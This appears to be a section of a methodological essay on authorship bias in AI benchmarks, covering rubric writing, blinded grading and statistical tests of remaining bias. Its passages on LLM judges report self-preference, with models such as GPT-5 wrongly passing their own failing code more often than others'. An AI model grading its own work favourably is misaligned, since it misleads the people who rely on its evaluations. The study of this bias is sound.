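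Psychologists have a procedure for such disagreements called adversarial collaboration. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) describe an early example in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* Hertwig thought that people would stop making the well-known error of judging "A and B" more likely than A alone if they were asked about frequencies instead of probabilities, and Kahneman disagreed. They agreed on experiments to test this and ran them with Mellers as arbiter. In a psychotherapy trial run this way, supporters of each therapy would train its therapists, and both sides would agree on the outcome scale before the first patient enrols.

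Two rubric writers who disagree could look for a pair of trial memos that their rubrics rank in opposite orders. Each writer explains in advance why their order is right. An arbiter they both accept then reads the memos, without knowing which rubric favours which memo, and says which one the council should prefer. That decision settles how the rubric treats the difference between the memos, and the losing writer's objection stays on record.

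The procedure takes a third expert's time and can end in stalemate, leaving the builders with two rubrics. A more worrying outcome is quick agreement in which the same person always gives way, particularly if that person is junior to the other or paid by them. The builders can detect this by recording who proposed each criterion and who conceded.

Using many tasks can average out random differences between rubrics, but not a preference that the writer applies to every task. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* provides some evidence that random differences average out. Its three sets of rubrics were about equally good at telling better code changes from worse ones, at 0.842, 0.842 and 0.818 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed less on individual tasks, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.74. A single model wrote all three sets,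 so the differences between them were mostly random. If an economist thinks that cost should come first in every memo, that preference affects every task in the same direction, and adding tasks doesn't reduce it.

### Let outside experts challenge the reference answers

GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, shows how to separate the people who write answers from those who check them. Rein and colleagues (2023) had a specialist write each question and a second specialist in the same field answer it without seeing the key. The second specialist then read the writer's answer and explanation and suggested changes. The writer revised the question, and a third specialist answered the new version. Writers earned bonuses when specialists got their questions right and skilled people from other fields got them wrong, which gave the writers a reason to produce clear questions with defensible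 answers.

The specialists matched the key 65% of the time, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they recognised in retrospect. In the remaining quarter or so of cases, they gave a different answer for some other reason. A builder who only asked specialists whether the key looked right would probably have heard about far fewer of these disagreements. BusinessCaseBench's annotators answered a yes-or-no question like this, and all three approved all ten questions and solutions. The materials had already passed several filters and may have been fine, but approval from a check that rejected nothing is weak evidence of that.

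For a task that calls for judgement, the challenger could outline an answer before reading the reference, then list every difference between the two. The builders would reply to each point in writing by correcting the reference, accepting the challenger's approach as an alternative, or giving evidence against it. This takes hours per task. If the challengers raise almost no objections, they may have seen the reference too early or share its author's school of thought.

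*LifeSciBench* is stricter, requiring each task to have either a verifiable answer or at least 90% agreement among domain experts. With five experts, 90% agreement would mean unanimity. If each expert independently had a 90% chance of agreeing with a sound reference answer, all five would agree only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so the rule would reject about four in ten sound tasks. Keeping only tasks on which experts mostly agree reduces authorship bias, but it makes the scores less informative about how models handle questions on which experts disagree.

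### Freeze the rubric and log later changes

Once the writers have reconciled their rubrics and answered the challenges, the builders should save a dated copy that they can't alter unnoticed, before anyone grades a real candidate. Small edits after that can change the results. When *RubricAtlas* counted only a random subset of each task's requirements, a different AI agent took the lead on 45% of tasks. Someone who knows the scores could therefore change the winner on many tasks just by dropping criteria, and could give a plausible reason for each one.

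*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* applies the same principle to its LLM judge. The standards are final before the team starts adjusting the judge, so the team has to bring the judge closer to the experts' labels instead of redefining the labels to suit it.

Freezing means leaving some known faults in place, at least until the next version. If a fault is too serious to leave, such as a reference memo that copied a cost from the wrong row, the builders should correct it and record the date, the reason, who proposed the change, whether that person had seen the scores, and how the change affects each candidate. They also have to regrade everyone, including the people in the human baseline, because scores from different versions aren't comparable.

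The log also shows whether corrections keep favoring the same candidate. Honest corrections should help different candidates at different times, so if eight in a row narrow the gap between a model and the experts, somebody who hasn't seen the scores should review them.

### Models as rubric writers

Using a language model instead of two experts produces a rubric in seconds, but RubricBench found that LLM judges were less accurate with rubrics they had written themselves than with human ones. Seven judges compared 1,147 pairs of answers for which the better answer was already known from human preferences. They picked the better answer 47% to 60% of the time with their own rubrics and 73% to 85% of the time with the human rubrics, and the gap was between 22 and 28 points for every judge.

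Some of the models' rubrics missed the point of the task. One user asked for code that converts database queries from one language to another in "all the cases", which isn't feasible. The human-written rubric required the answer to say so. The model's rubric required specific software libraries that the user hadn't mentioned, and it rejected the answer that explained the problem and offered a partial solution.

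In a more debatable example, a user asked what the savings on 120,000 would be after 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human rubric rewarded asking for the rate, while the model's rubric rewarded a calculation that assumed 3%. Some users would probably prefer a clearly labelled estimate, so the human rubric also reflects a preference.

The size of the gap depends partly on how Zhang and colleagues chose the pairs. They deliberately looked for cases that are hard for models, where the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident, or where LLM judges made reasoning errors. They also report that 54% to 76% of the criteria from five automatic methods matched nothing in the human rubric, and they call these criteria hallucinations. The same measure would count any new criterion from a second human expert as a hallucination.

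The gap has also narrowed since. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reached about 82.8% on the same benchmark, 0.3 points behind the human rubrics with the same judge, although the human rubrics stayed ahead on safety questions. Simply asking a model for a rubric remains risky. Chen and colleagues cite a test in which such rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge from 55.6% without a rubric to 42.9%.

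Even an accurate method of producing rubrics can be unsuitable for comparing models with people. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline whose rubrics came closer than those of any rival method tested to ranking answers as expert rubrics do. The pipeline collects sample answers from a stronger and a weaker model, and removes any criterion that the weaker model meets more often than the stronger one by over 10 percentage points. This is a sensible way to find bad criteria when the stronger model is better in every respect.

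But suppose the council wants two pages, and the weaker model keeps to that limit more often than the stronger one. The pipeline would drop the length criterion, and the civil engineer who kept to two pages would get no credit for it. The method tends to remove criteria on which the stronger model does badly, and human experts may do best on some of them.

Models are more useful for adding criteria after the human writers have finished. The builders should use models from several companies, because Chen and colleagues also report that rubrics from different models diverge. The builders should also exclude the models that wrote criteria, and closely related models, from the ranking. Otherwise the benchmark is open to the criticism Wang and colleagues made of DeepResearch-Bench, whose top-ranked model had also written the criteria.

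### Use the task authors' knowledge without giving them the last word

Task authors can reply that they know best what a good answer looks like. A rubric written by people who don't understand the task would be worse than a biased one. The hydrologist who assembled the flood maps knows that one of them predates a new embankment, but two outside writers might miss that and reward memos that rely on the old map.

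Authors who know a task well can forget what they asked for. According to *FinAutoRubric* (2026), the expert rubrics of the FrontierFinance benchmark list many facts that the questions don't request. Someone who has spent days with the files may feel that these facts obviously belong in the answer, but a candidate has to work out what to include from the question alone.

The builders can use the author's knowledge by asking for facts and preferences separately. Before the outside writers start, the hydrologist gives both the same fact sheet, with the relevant calculations, the sources and the warning about the old map. The sheet leaves out which option is better and how many points anything is worth. The hydrologist answers any questions in writing, and both writers see the replies.

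Once both rubrics are finished, the hydrologist reads them and can object to any criterion or propose new ones, with a written justification like those that ProfBench requires. An objection about a checkable fact, such as the date of the map, is settled by checking the evidence. If the hydrologist disagrees with how much weight cost should have, the outside writers decide and the dissent goes into the log.

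If the author is still convinced that the outsiders got it wrong, other experts can choose between the two versions. In *FinAutoRubric*, analysts see two anonymised rubrics for the same question, one by an expert and one from the paper's own system, and pick the better one. The hydrologist's rubric and the outsiders' could be compared the same way. If most of the experts choose the hydrologist's without knowing who wrote it, the builders have a good reason to use it.

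## Blinding the grading

Even if two outsiders write the flood rubric before seeing any memos, a grader still has to decide whether "future rainfall is hard to predict" counts as naming the largest uncertainty. A grader who knows that a model wrote those words may judge them strictly, then unknowingly be more generous when the civil engineer writes much the same thing. In blinded grading, the grader doesn't know who or what produced an answer, or how other graders scored it.

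### What to hide, and how

| What to hide | How it could sway a grader | How to hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a person or a model wrote the answer | The grader may distrust model prose, or expect it to be thorough | Remove names, greetings and file data, use one format, and mix human and model answers in every batch |
| Which person or model wrote it | A good or bad impression carries over to the next answer | Give each answer a new random code and shuffle the order for each grader |
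| Other graders' scores | The grader may fall into line | Collect scores separately and lock them before any discussion |
| An LLM judge's verdict | The grader may confirm it without checking | Reveal it only after the grader's own verdict is locked |
| The hypothesis | The grader may supply the result the builders hope for | Recruit graders from outside the team and don't tell them what the study compares |
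| The weight of each criterion | The grader may bend the one verdict that decides the outcome | Ask for verdicts only and let a program add up the points |

Someone who does no grading should keep the list that matches codes to authors, and open it only after all grades are submitted. For the flood memos, this coordinator would delete the engineer's letterhead and the model's closing offer to expand any section. The coordinator would then put the two memos in a batch with several others from each source.

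*sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026) hides the criteria's severity weights from its grader, a language model, so that the model can't grade the most important criteria more leniently. The benchmark has 60 software-engineering tasks with a median of 22 criteria each, and an attempt fails if it misses any criterion in the two highest severity classes.

Benchmark builders can easily reveal their hypothesis in their instructions to raters. TASTE's raters, for instance, read that they should aim for better taste than current models have.

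Putting every answer in the same format hides differences in presentation that should count when presentation is part of the task. A council, for example, might reasonably prefer the memo with the clearer map. One grader can judge the content from plain text while another judges the original layout. Asking a language model to rewrite all the answers in a uniform style would be riskier, because the model could fix a weak argument or make a good one less clear.

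### When style gives the source away

Removing model names often isn't enough to blind graders. For *GDPval*, experts from each task's occupation ranked the work. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the file names but didn't change the style or content. They warn that experts may still have recognised some models, because OpenAI's often used em dashes, Claude frequently wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok.

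Faults can identify a model too. More than half of GPT-5's PDF files contained stray black squares. An expert could fairly mark a file down for them, but an expert who had seen a few such files might also recognise GPT-5 on the next task and expect poor work.

Small leaks in blinding matter most when a comparison is close. The best model in the 2025 study, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human professional in 47.6% of comparisons. If graders had ruled against it in just three of every hundred comparisons because they recognized its work, perfect blinding would have put it above 50%.

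Some results that carry the *GDPval* name now come from automated graders. Patwardhan and colleagues released an experimental one that agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and they still recommended human grading. The testing firm Artificial Analysis has since built GDPval-AA, a version in which a language model makes the comparisons. Readers therefore need to check whether humans or a model graded a given result.

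### Asking graders to guess

Builders can test the blinding by asking graders to guess the source of each answer. The question should come after the grades are locked, because asking earlier would prompt graders to look for clues. Graders should be able to answer "don't know", and those who do guess should say what gave the source away.

Medical researchers often summarise such guesses with an index that Bang and colleagues proposed in 2004. They calculate it separately for each source by subtracting the number of wrong guesses from the number of correct ones and dividing by the total number of answers, including "don't know". Zero means the guesses were no better than chance, and 1 means every guess was right.

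Suppose graders guess the source of 40 model memos, getting 28 right and 8 wrong and answering "don't know" for 4. The index is (28 − 8) / 40 = 0.5. For 40 human memos, they get 17 right and 17 wrong, so the index is 0. The graders can recognise the model memos but not the human ones, which an overall success rate of 45 out of 80 would not show.

A correct guess doesn't prove that the blinding failed. If models write better memos and graders expect them to, the graders will guess correctly from quality alone. The graders' stated reasons help show whether the blinding failed. "It offered to expand any section" is a clue that the coordinator should have removed, while "it was the only one to get the costs right" is a judgement of the work. Because graders may guess from quality, a link between guesses and scores doesn't show which caused the other.

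If graders recognise a source by its style, as they often could with LMCA's critiques, builders can recruit graders who haven't seen that model's or author's work. They can also publish the index, so that readers don't take "blinded" to mean that no grader could identify the source.

### How much difference an unblinded assessor makes

The best evidence comes from medicine, where an assessor who knows which treatment a patient received may see the improvement they hope for. Hróbjartsson and colleagues looked for randomised trials in which both a blinded and an unblinded assessor judged the same outcome. The treatment and the trial are the same, so a difference between their estimates probably comes from the assessors.

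| Review | Outcome | Trials (patients) in main analysis | Unblinded compared with blinded assessors | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Yes or no, such as "improved" | 21 (4,391) | Odds ratio multiplied by 0.64 (0.43 to 0.96) | 36% |
| 2013 | Score on a scale | 16 (2,854) | Effect larger by 0.23 standard deviations (0.06 to 0.40) | 68% |
| 2014 | Time until an event | 11 (1,969) | Hazard ratio multiplied by 0.73 (0.57 to 0.93) | 27% |

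*Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports the same three estimates, and *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* gives the same range of exaggeration, from 27% to 68%. In the first and third rows, a ratio below 1 means the unblinded assessors made the treatment look better.

Changing 10 of 200 verdicts can produce a bias of this size. Suppose 100 patients receive a treatment and 100 don't. The blinded assessor finds that 40 treated and 50 untreated patients are still ill, which gives an odds ratio of (40/60) / (50/50) = 0.67. The unblinded assessor agrees about every untreated patient but counts 10 of the 40 ill treated patients as recovered. The odds ratio falls to (30/70) / (50/50) = 0.43, which is 0.64 times the first figure.

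The two assessors agree on 190 of 200 patients (95%), with a Cohen's kappa of 0.90, which is excellent by the usual standards. The bias is still large because all ten disagreements favour the treatment. High agreement between a benchmark's graders therefore doesn't show that blinding was unnecessary. The direction of the bias in this example is also realistic, since *Blinding in trials of interventional procedures is possible and worthwhile* reports that Hróbjartsson and colleagues found that unblinded assessors tended to over-rate treated patients.

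Other medical evidence is weaker or contradictory. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* pooled four studies that mixed objective and subjective outcomes and found a ratio of odds ratios of 1.01, which means practically no bias. Objective outcomes such as death leave an assessor little room for interpretation, but *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* found no effect on subjective outcomes either, with a ratio of 1.01 for those outcomes and 1.00 across all 858 trials. Assessors may have less of a stake in side effects than in recovery.

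Most studies of blinding compare blinded trials with separate, unblinded trials, which may differ in many other ways. *The impact of blinding on trial results* rates the evidence from these comparisons as low in certainty and the evidence from comparisons within the same trial as moderate. Both kinds of evidence suggest that unblinded assessors exaggerate benefits.

Deciding whether a memo "names the largest uncertainty" is more like judging a patient's improvement than recording a death, so the three reviews are the better guide for rubric grading. But their percentages don't apply to rubric grading, because doctors usually hope that a treatment works, while graders might hope that either the model or the human wins.

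*Blinding in Clinical Trials* warns that no analysis can reliably correct for this kind of bias once it is in the data. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* found 18 trials in which assessors or clinicians rated the patients. All 18 reported blinding the assessors, but five didn't say how they maintained it.

### Engineers who saw the models' verdicts

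Heiner and colleagues wanted to know whether language models can grade software work as well as engineers can. On five tasks, two engineers judged whether attempts met individual rubric criteria. The second engineer didn't see the first one's labels, but whenever three candidate model graders were unanimous, both engineers saw the models' verdict before confirming or overturning it.

Over 293 verdicts, each model agreed with the first engineer 85% or 86% of the time, and the second engineer agreed with the first 85% of the time. Heiner and colleagues conclude that the models agree with engineers about as often as engineers agree with one another.

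Both agreement figures are hard to interpret because the engineers saw the models' verdicts. Suppose that each engineer would independently disagree with 15% of the unanimous verdicts if they judged without seeing them. Each engineer would then agree with the models on 85% of the verdicts, and the engineers would agree with each other on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5%. If seeing the verdicts halves each engineer's disagreement rate to 7.5%, agreement with the models rises to 92.5% and agreement between the engineers rises to 86%.

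Both figures go up, and in this example the human one goes up more, so the procedure doesn't necessarily make the models look better relative to the second engineer. But it does mean neither figure measures independent agreement. The effect could be small, since an experienced engineer may check each verdict carefully. But in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, online workers' labels overlapped with GPT-4's twice as much when the workers saw its suggestions.

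Showing the models' verdicts presumably saved the engineers time. Hiding a random fifth of the verdicts would be a less time-consuming fix than hiding them all. If the engineers disagree with the models more often on those items than on the rest, the difference shows how much the verdicts influenced them.

The engineers also chose the better of two attempts at the same task, for 15 pairs. The second engineer and Gemini 4 Argon each matched the first engineer on 14 pairs, Claude Fable 5.1 on 13 and GPT-6 Astra on only 9, although it had done as well as the others on individual criteria. With 15 pairs this could be chance, but a grader can also apply most criteria correctly and still prefer the worse attempt.

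### Blinded graders with a stake in the result

Hiding the source doesn't make a grader neutral about the hypothesis. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin et al., 2026) describes a method developed at Meta for making models write more like experts. A program repeatedly revises the instructions for writing rubrics until expert text scores higher than model text, and Qwen3.5-27B then trains against the resulting rubrics.

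To check that the writing had improved, the researchers compared texts from the trained and untrained models without knowing which model wrote which. The trained model won 16 to 2 on missing sections of the researchers' own papers and 19 to 1 in a small study of story continuations, which the researchers also ran. Novaknown points out in *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) that 18 of the 38 human judgements were therefore authors rating sections of their own papers.

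It makes sense to ask a paper's authors, because nobody knows better what its introduction should say. Chance isn't a plausible explanation for the 16 to 2 result, since 18 flips of a fair coin would produce a split at least that lopsided about once in 760 attempts.

The blinding is less convincing than the numbers. The researchers report that the untrained model often turned a section into a miniature version of the whole paper, a habit the method was meant to remove. Anyone who had worked on the project would probably recognise this habit, and could then prefer the other text because it was better, because they knew it came from their own model, or both. The same people had also decided that the habit was a fault. Researchers who had written other papers and knew nothing about the method could have judged sections of their own papers with the same expertise and no stake in the result.

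Li and colleagues call both tests small and preliminary. The tests also compare two versions of a model, so they can't show that the trained one writes as well as an expert.

### Rubric scores or a direct preference

*GDPval*'s experts ranked whole pieces of work, while most benchmarks in the earlier sections add up points. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 30 legal tasks with 51 practising lawyers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers to each task, following instructions to make them excellent, good or intermediate on six qualities, including precision, completeness and nuance. On any one task, a lawyer either scored three answers against a rubric written by legal experts or chose the better answer in each pair.

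| | Direct preference | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| How often the answer meant to be better came out ahead | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, lawyers pooled | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per evaluation | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The first row is the easiest to interpret. The second looks more dramatic because it combines the judgements of about 17 lawyers on each pair of quality levels in each task, so a modest advantage per judgement adds up to an almost perfect ranking. When answers of different quality were compared on a single rubric criterion, they received the same points about three quarters of the time.

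Length explains much of the lawyers' success with direct preference. The better answers were usually longer, so the researchers rewrote the weaker ones to be longer instead and had lawyers judge 300 such pairs. Assuming that extra length helps a good answer as much as shortness hurts it, they attribute to length about 11 of the 16.9 points by which direct preference beat guessing, or 66%. Without those 11 points, direct preference would have picked the intended answer about 56% of the time, close to the rubric's 54%, although length may have helped the rubric too. Some of the extra length was probably justified, since covering more exceptions takes more words.

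The "correct" order is also a golden label that the researchers created, because they chose the six qualities and worded the instructions. If a rubric rewards finding the right clause but the instructions call for nuance, the rubric can fail this test without being bad.

When graders give a direct preference, the benchmark's authors have no criteria to slant, but graders are free to reward length, polish or a style they recognise. A rubric limits that freedom but builds the authors' choices into every score.

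Builders could use both the rubric and blinded preferences from a separate group of graders. At the speeds that Yang and colleagues measured, adding the preferences would take about 40% more grading time than using the rubric alone. If the experts prefer the civil engineer's memo but the model's scores higher on the rubric, the builders have a specific disagreement to investigate.

### LLM judges are not neutral by default

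A language model used as a blinded grader has no career interest in the results, but it can still favour its own answers, a tendency known as self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tests whether explicit criteria prevent this. The researchers used criteria that a program can check, such as "no commas" or whether code passes a given test, so they knew when a judge was wrong.

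One measure of self-preference uses only the criteria that an answer fails. If a judge wrongly passes 6% of the criteria that its own answers fail and 4% of those that unrelated models' answers fail, the ratio is 6 / 4 = 1.5. A judge with no self-preference has a ratio of 1, even if it is lenient in general.

On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the ratio was about 20 for GPT-5, about 6 for GPT-oss-120B and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3 235B showed no clear self-preference. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so its high ratio is based on a small number of errors. Those errors still favoured its own code, and the ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups of problems sorted by difficulty, so the code being harder to judge doesn't fully explain the preference.

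Pombal and colleagues also used HealthBench, which grades medical conversations on criteria that are often subjective. GPT-5 gave its own answers a relative bonus of between four and five points out of 100, and the small Gemma 3 4B gave its own almost 11. Some models, including the Llama family, did not favor their own answers. These figures are less certain than the programming results because the reference was a majority vote of five models, not doctors.

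*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* found no self-preference on its exam questions. Its GPT-5.6 Luna judges gave Luna's answers 0.874 of full marks and Claude Sonnet 5's answers 0.886. Its Sonnet judges gave them 0.861 and 0.864, respectively. Both sets of judges scored Sonnet's answers slightly higher, and the Sonnet judges did so by a smaller margin.

The two findings may be compatible. The judges had an official answer to compare with for most of the exam questions, whereas judging code requires working out what the code does. The exam study also averaged over all marks, and the answers had earned most of them. If answers should lose 13% of the marks, and a judge wrongly awards 6% of those marks to its own answers and 4% to others, self-preference raises its own average by only 0.13 × 0.02, or about 0.003, which is too little for a study with 24 questions to detect. The exam study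 is therefore good evidence that self-preference does little damage when the judge has a reliable key, but weak evidence that judges have no self-preference.

Unlike those two studies, Li and colleagues compared models with people. They asked models to write a missing section of a published paper at about the length of the original. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 each judged both models' sections against the human ones, seeing every pair in both orders. They preferred the model's section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. Some of the model sections may have been better, but a preference for model prose would produce the same result, and removing the names wouldn't prevent that preference.

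Builders can limit the effect of self-preference by excluding the judge's own model family from the ranking, or by taking a majority vote of judges from several companies. Pombal and colleagues found that such a vote reduces self-preference without eliminating it. They also found that self-preference was much stronger when judges compared two answers directly than when they applied criteria. This is a reason to use rubrics with LLM judges, and the lawyers' results don't bear on it.

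The *sudo L7* leaderboard shows where self-preference could matter. Its grader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, reads the full record of each attempt, which probably reveals which company's agent did the work. The top three models are all from Anthropic, with pass rates from 46.1% to 52.2%, so favouritism towards OpenAI didn't put them there. But the next three models are within three points of one another. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol passes 33.9% of attempts and its GPT-6 Astra 31.1%, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 between them at 32.2%. Two points of favouritism could change their order, and so could sampling error alone.

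### A blinded grader still applies the rubric

Blinding does not correct a slanted rubric. A grader who doesn't know who wrote each flood memo would still rank the model's above the civil engineer's, because the rubric gives no points for construction time and the grader is right not to add any.

In Li and colleagues' work on rubrics, one judge, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, scored human and model versions of paper sections under a series of rubrics. The first rubrics listed the claims and results that a section should convey, which rewarded sections that summarised the whole paper. On five papers held out from revision, the human sections averaged 3.4 and the model's 7.6. After several rounds of revision, the rubrics rewarded economy and careful selection instead, and the human average rose to 5.0 while the model's fell to 2.7.

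The same judge's ranking reversed because the criteria had changed. The later rubrics may well describe good writing better, but the researchers chose them because they ranked the human text higher, so the human text's higher ranking isn't evidence that they do. Hiding who wrote each section would not have changed either result.

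## Measuring and reporting the bias that remains

Independent rubrics and blinded grading reduce authorship bias but don't eliminate it, and many published benchmarks have neither. Benchmark builders can measure the remaining bias with four tests, each of which needs outside experts for only a sample of the items.

### Score insiders and outside experts against the same labels

Several insiders and several outside experts rate the same items without discussing them. Nobody whose ratings went into the labels takes part.

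gap = average score of insiders − average score of outside experts

Suppose that insiders match the planning officer's choice on 80% of flood-memo pairs, outside experts on 68% and the best model on 74%. With this 12-point gap between the two groups, whether the builders could claim that the model beats "experts" would depend on which group they had recruited. If the gap is close to zero, the choice of baseline hardly matters, although the labels could still favour a view that both groups share. A large gap can come from the insiders' shared taste or their greater skill. Agreement among the outside experts helps to distinguish these causes, as the variance model described earlier shows.

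In a test of production, insiders may get higher grades because they write better memos. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, dealt with the same difficulty when they measured how much LLM judges favour their own answers. Their regression, adapted to authorship, is:

grade = a + b × outside score + g × insider

The grade is the mark under the authors' rubric. The outside score is the average mark from graders who have no connection to the authors and don't use their rubric. "Insider" is 1 if an insider wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, so g is the bonus that an insider's answer gets over an equally good answer by someone else. In the paper's illustration of a biased judge, a is 0, b is 0.8 and g is 0.25. An answer with an outside score of 0.5 then gets a grade of 0.65 if the judge wrote it and 0.40 if another model did.

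When the outside scores are noisy, some of the real difference in quality shows up as bias in the regression. The error is b × (1 − reliability) × the true difference in quality between the two groups of answers, where reliability is the share of the variation in outside scores that reflects quality. In *Play Favorites*, three trained people scored each answer, and their agreement averaged 0.28 on Krippendorff's alpha. At face value, that implies a reliability of about 0.54 for the average of the three scores. With b at 0.8, about 37% of any real difference in quality would then look like bias. Alpha is hard to interpret here because the scores were lopsided, but builders who use this method should still have several outside graders mark each answer.

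### Rebuild the labels from outside experts alone

Outside experts label a sample of the items again, and the builders rescore every model and person against the new labels. The usual way to compare the two rankings is Kendall's τ (tau):

τ = (pairs of candidates in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

It is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

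A high τ can hide the comparison that matters most. Suppose a benchmark ranks 19 models and one human baseline, which makes 190 pairs. With the new labels, the human baseline overtakes three models and nothing else changes. Three pairs have reversed, so τ is (187 − 3) / 190 = 0.97, yet three claims that a model outperforms experts are now false. The builders should therefore also report how far the gap between models and people has moved:

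shift = (model − people, with outside labels) − (model − people, with the authors' labels)

The new labels can't come from the people in the baseline. They should also have as many raters per item as the old labels, because noisier labels lower everyone's score and narrow the gaps between scores.

### Regrade a sample under a second rubric

Someone from outside the team writes a second rubric before seeing any answers, and the same graders use it to re-mark a random sample of answers. The formula for the shift is the same, with the two rubrics in place of the two sets of labels. On the flood memos, the model scored one point higher than the civil engineer under the economist's rubric and three points lower under the rubric that gave points for building time, a shift of −4 points.

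The shift on one item is weak evidence, so the builders need the average shift over many. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of d points at the usual 5% significance level, they need about (2.8 × s / d)² items, where s is the standard deviation of the shift between items. If s is 2 points out of 10, detecting a shift of 1 point takes about 31 items and detecting half a point takes about 125. Graders' scores also vary from day to day, so the builders should have some answers regraded under the original rubric to measure how much of s comes from that variation.

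If scores change a lot under a second writer's rubric, the result depends on the rubric. The change doesn't show which rubric is better, so the benchmark's builders should publish both scores. A small change is reassuring only if there was some reason to expect the second writer to disagree with the first.

### Leave each rater out of the average they are scored against

As with LMCA's final ratings, people have an advantage when the label is an average that includes their own ratings. To remove it, builders can score each rater against the average of the others:

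score of rater r = correlation between r's ratings and the average of everyone else's

Suppose four people rate each memo, and each rating is the memo's true quality (variance 1) plus independent noise (variance 0.5), so each person's ratings have variance 1.5. Averaging the four ratings divides the noise variance by four, so the label has variance 1 + 0.125 = 1.125. The ratings of a model exactly as good as one person also have variance 1.5.

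| Who is scored | Against whom | Covariance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the four people | All four | 1.125 | 1.125 / √(1.5 × 1.125) = 0.87 |
| One of the four people | The other three | 1 | 1 / √(1.5 × 1.167) = 0.76 |
| The model | All four | 1 | 1 / √(1.5 × 1.125) = 0.77 |

The full average contains a quarter of the person's own noise, which raises their covariance with it. That alone puts the person 0.10 ahead of an equally good model. Leaving the person out of the average removes this advantage but puts the model very slightly ahead, because the model is still scored against an average of four people, which is less noisy than an average of three. To compare them exactly, the builders can score the model against the same four averages of three, which gives 0.76 for both.

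This test doesn't remove the advantage of a shared view. If the four people are insiders with the view and noise variances used earlier (0.3 and 0.2), each correlates 0.91 with the other three, while an equally accurate outside expert correlates 0.70 with them.

Two published procedures formally test whether a model can stand in for a human rater. One of them, *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), leaves out each rater in turn and compares how well the model and the excluded rater represent the remaining raters. The model passes if it does better than at least half of the human raters, after an allowance for being cheaper.

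*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that test's requirement that the same people rate every item. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items and at least three human ratings for each, replaces one of the ratings with the model's, and compares agreement before and after. By default, the model passes if it adds no more than 10% to the disagreement, with 95% confidence. For example, if people's agreement is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so agreement may fall to 0.56 with the model on the panel. With a standard prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, across 20 datasets.

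A model can pass the test by agreeing with the majority of a mixed pool of raters while disagreeing with a smaller group in it, so Omar and colleagues suggest running the test within each group. For authorship bias, the groups would be insiders and outside experts, with three ratings per item from each. TASTE has four ratings per proposal, but more than half of LMCA's critiques have only one.

### Few experts make for wide intervals

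Omar and colleagues find that about 100 items are often enough for their test. But the test doesn't use the raters' identities, so it can't account for whether other raters would have judged differently. If the pool is three colleagues, 100 items can show whether the model can replace one of them, but not whether it can replace experts in general.

An interval for experts in general needs a term for the differences between them:

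squared standard error = (variance between experts / number of experts) + (variance between items / number of items) + (remaining variance / (experts × items))

Suppose outside experts match the labels 70% of the time on average, and individual experts' long-run rates have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. The total variance is then 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, of which 0.0064 is between experts. If another 0.05 is between items, 0.154 remains.

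| Experts | Items | Judgements | Standard error, items only | Standard error, items and experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 400 | 3.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 4 | 400 | 1,600 | 1.5 points | 4.3 points |
| 16 | 100 | 1,600 | 2.4 points | 3.2 points |

Having four experts each rate 400 items is much less precise than having sixteen each rate 100, although both designs use the same number of judgements. The four-expert design looks best if the builders ignore the variation between experts. Four experts also give a poor estimate of that variation, so the multiplier for a 95% interval can be as high as 3.2 instead of the usual 2. The interval for this design could therefore be about ±16 points, compared with ±6 when only the variation between items is counted.

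Builders who prefer simulation can resample experts and items together and recalculate the result each time. When there are few experts, this slightly understates the standard error that comes from the experts, by about 13% with four.

The first test also needs a minimum number of people. With three insiders and three outside experts, there are 20 ways to choose which three of the six count as insiders. Even if every insider outscores every outside expert, chance would produce a split that extreme, in either direction, 10% of the time. With three insiders and five outside experts, there are 56 ways, and the figure falls to 3.6%. Most teams can't find more insiders but can recruit more outside experts, so if money is short, they should usually cut items before experts.

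### What happened when search researchers changed the judges

Researchers who evaluate search engines have been rebuilding labels since the 1960s. Their benchmarks consist of search topics, a collection of documents, and a list of the documents relevant to each topic. At TREC, a series of evaluations organised by the US standards institute NIST, the author of a task also writes its golden labels. *Don’t Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) explains that the person who invented a topic decides which documents are relevant to it.

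*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) tested whether the choice of assessor affects how search systems rank by comparing the original judgements with those of other assessors. The assessors disagreed a great deal, with an overlap of only about 0.4 between the sets of documents they called relevant, where 1 would mean identical sets. But the system rankings barely changed, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between 0.89 and 0.95.

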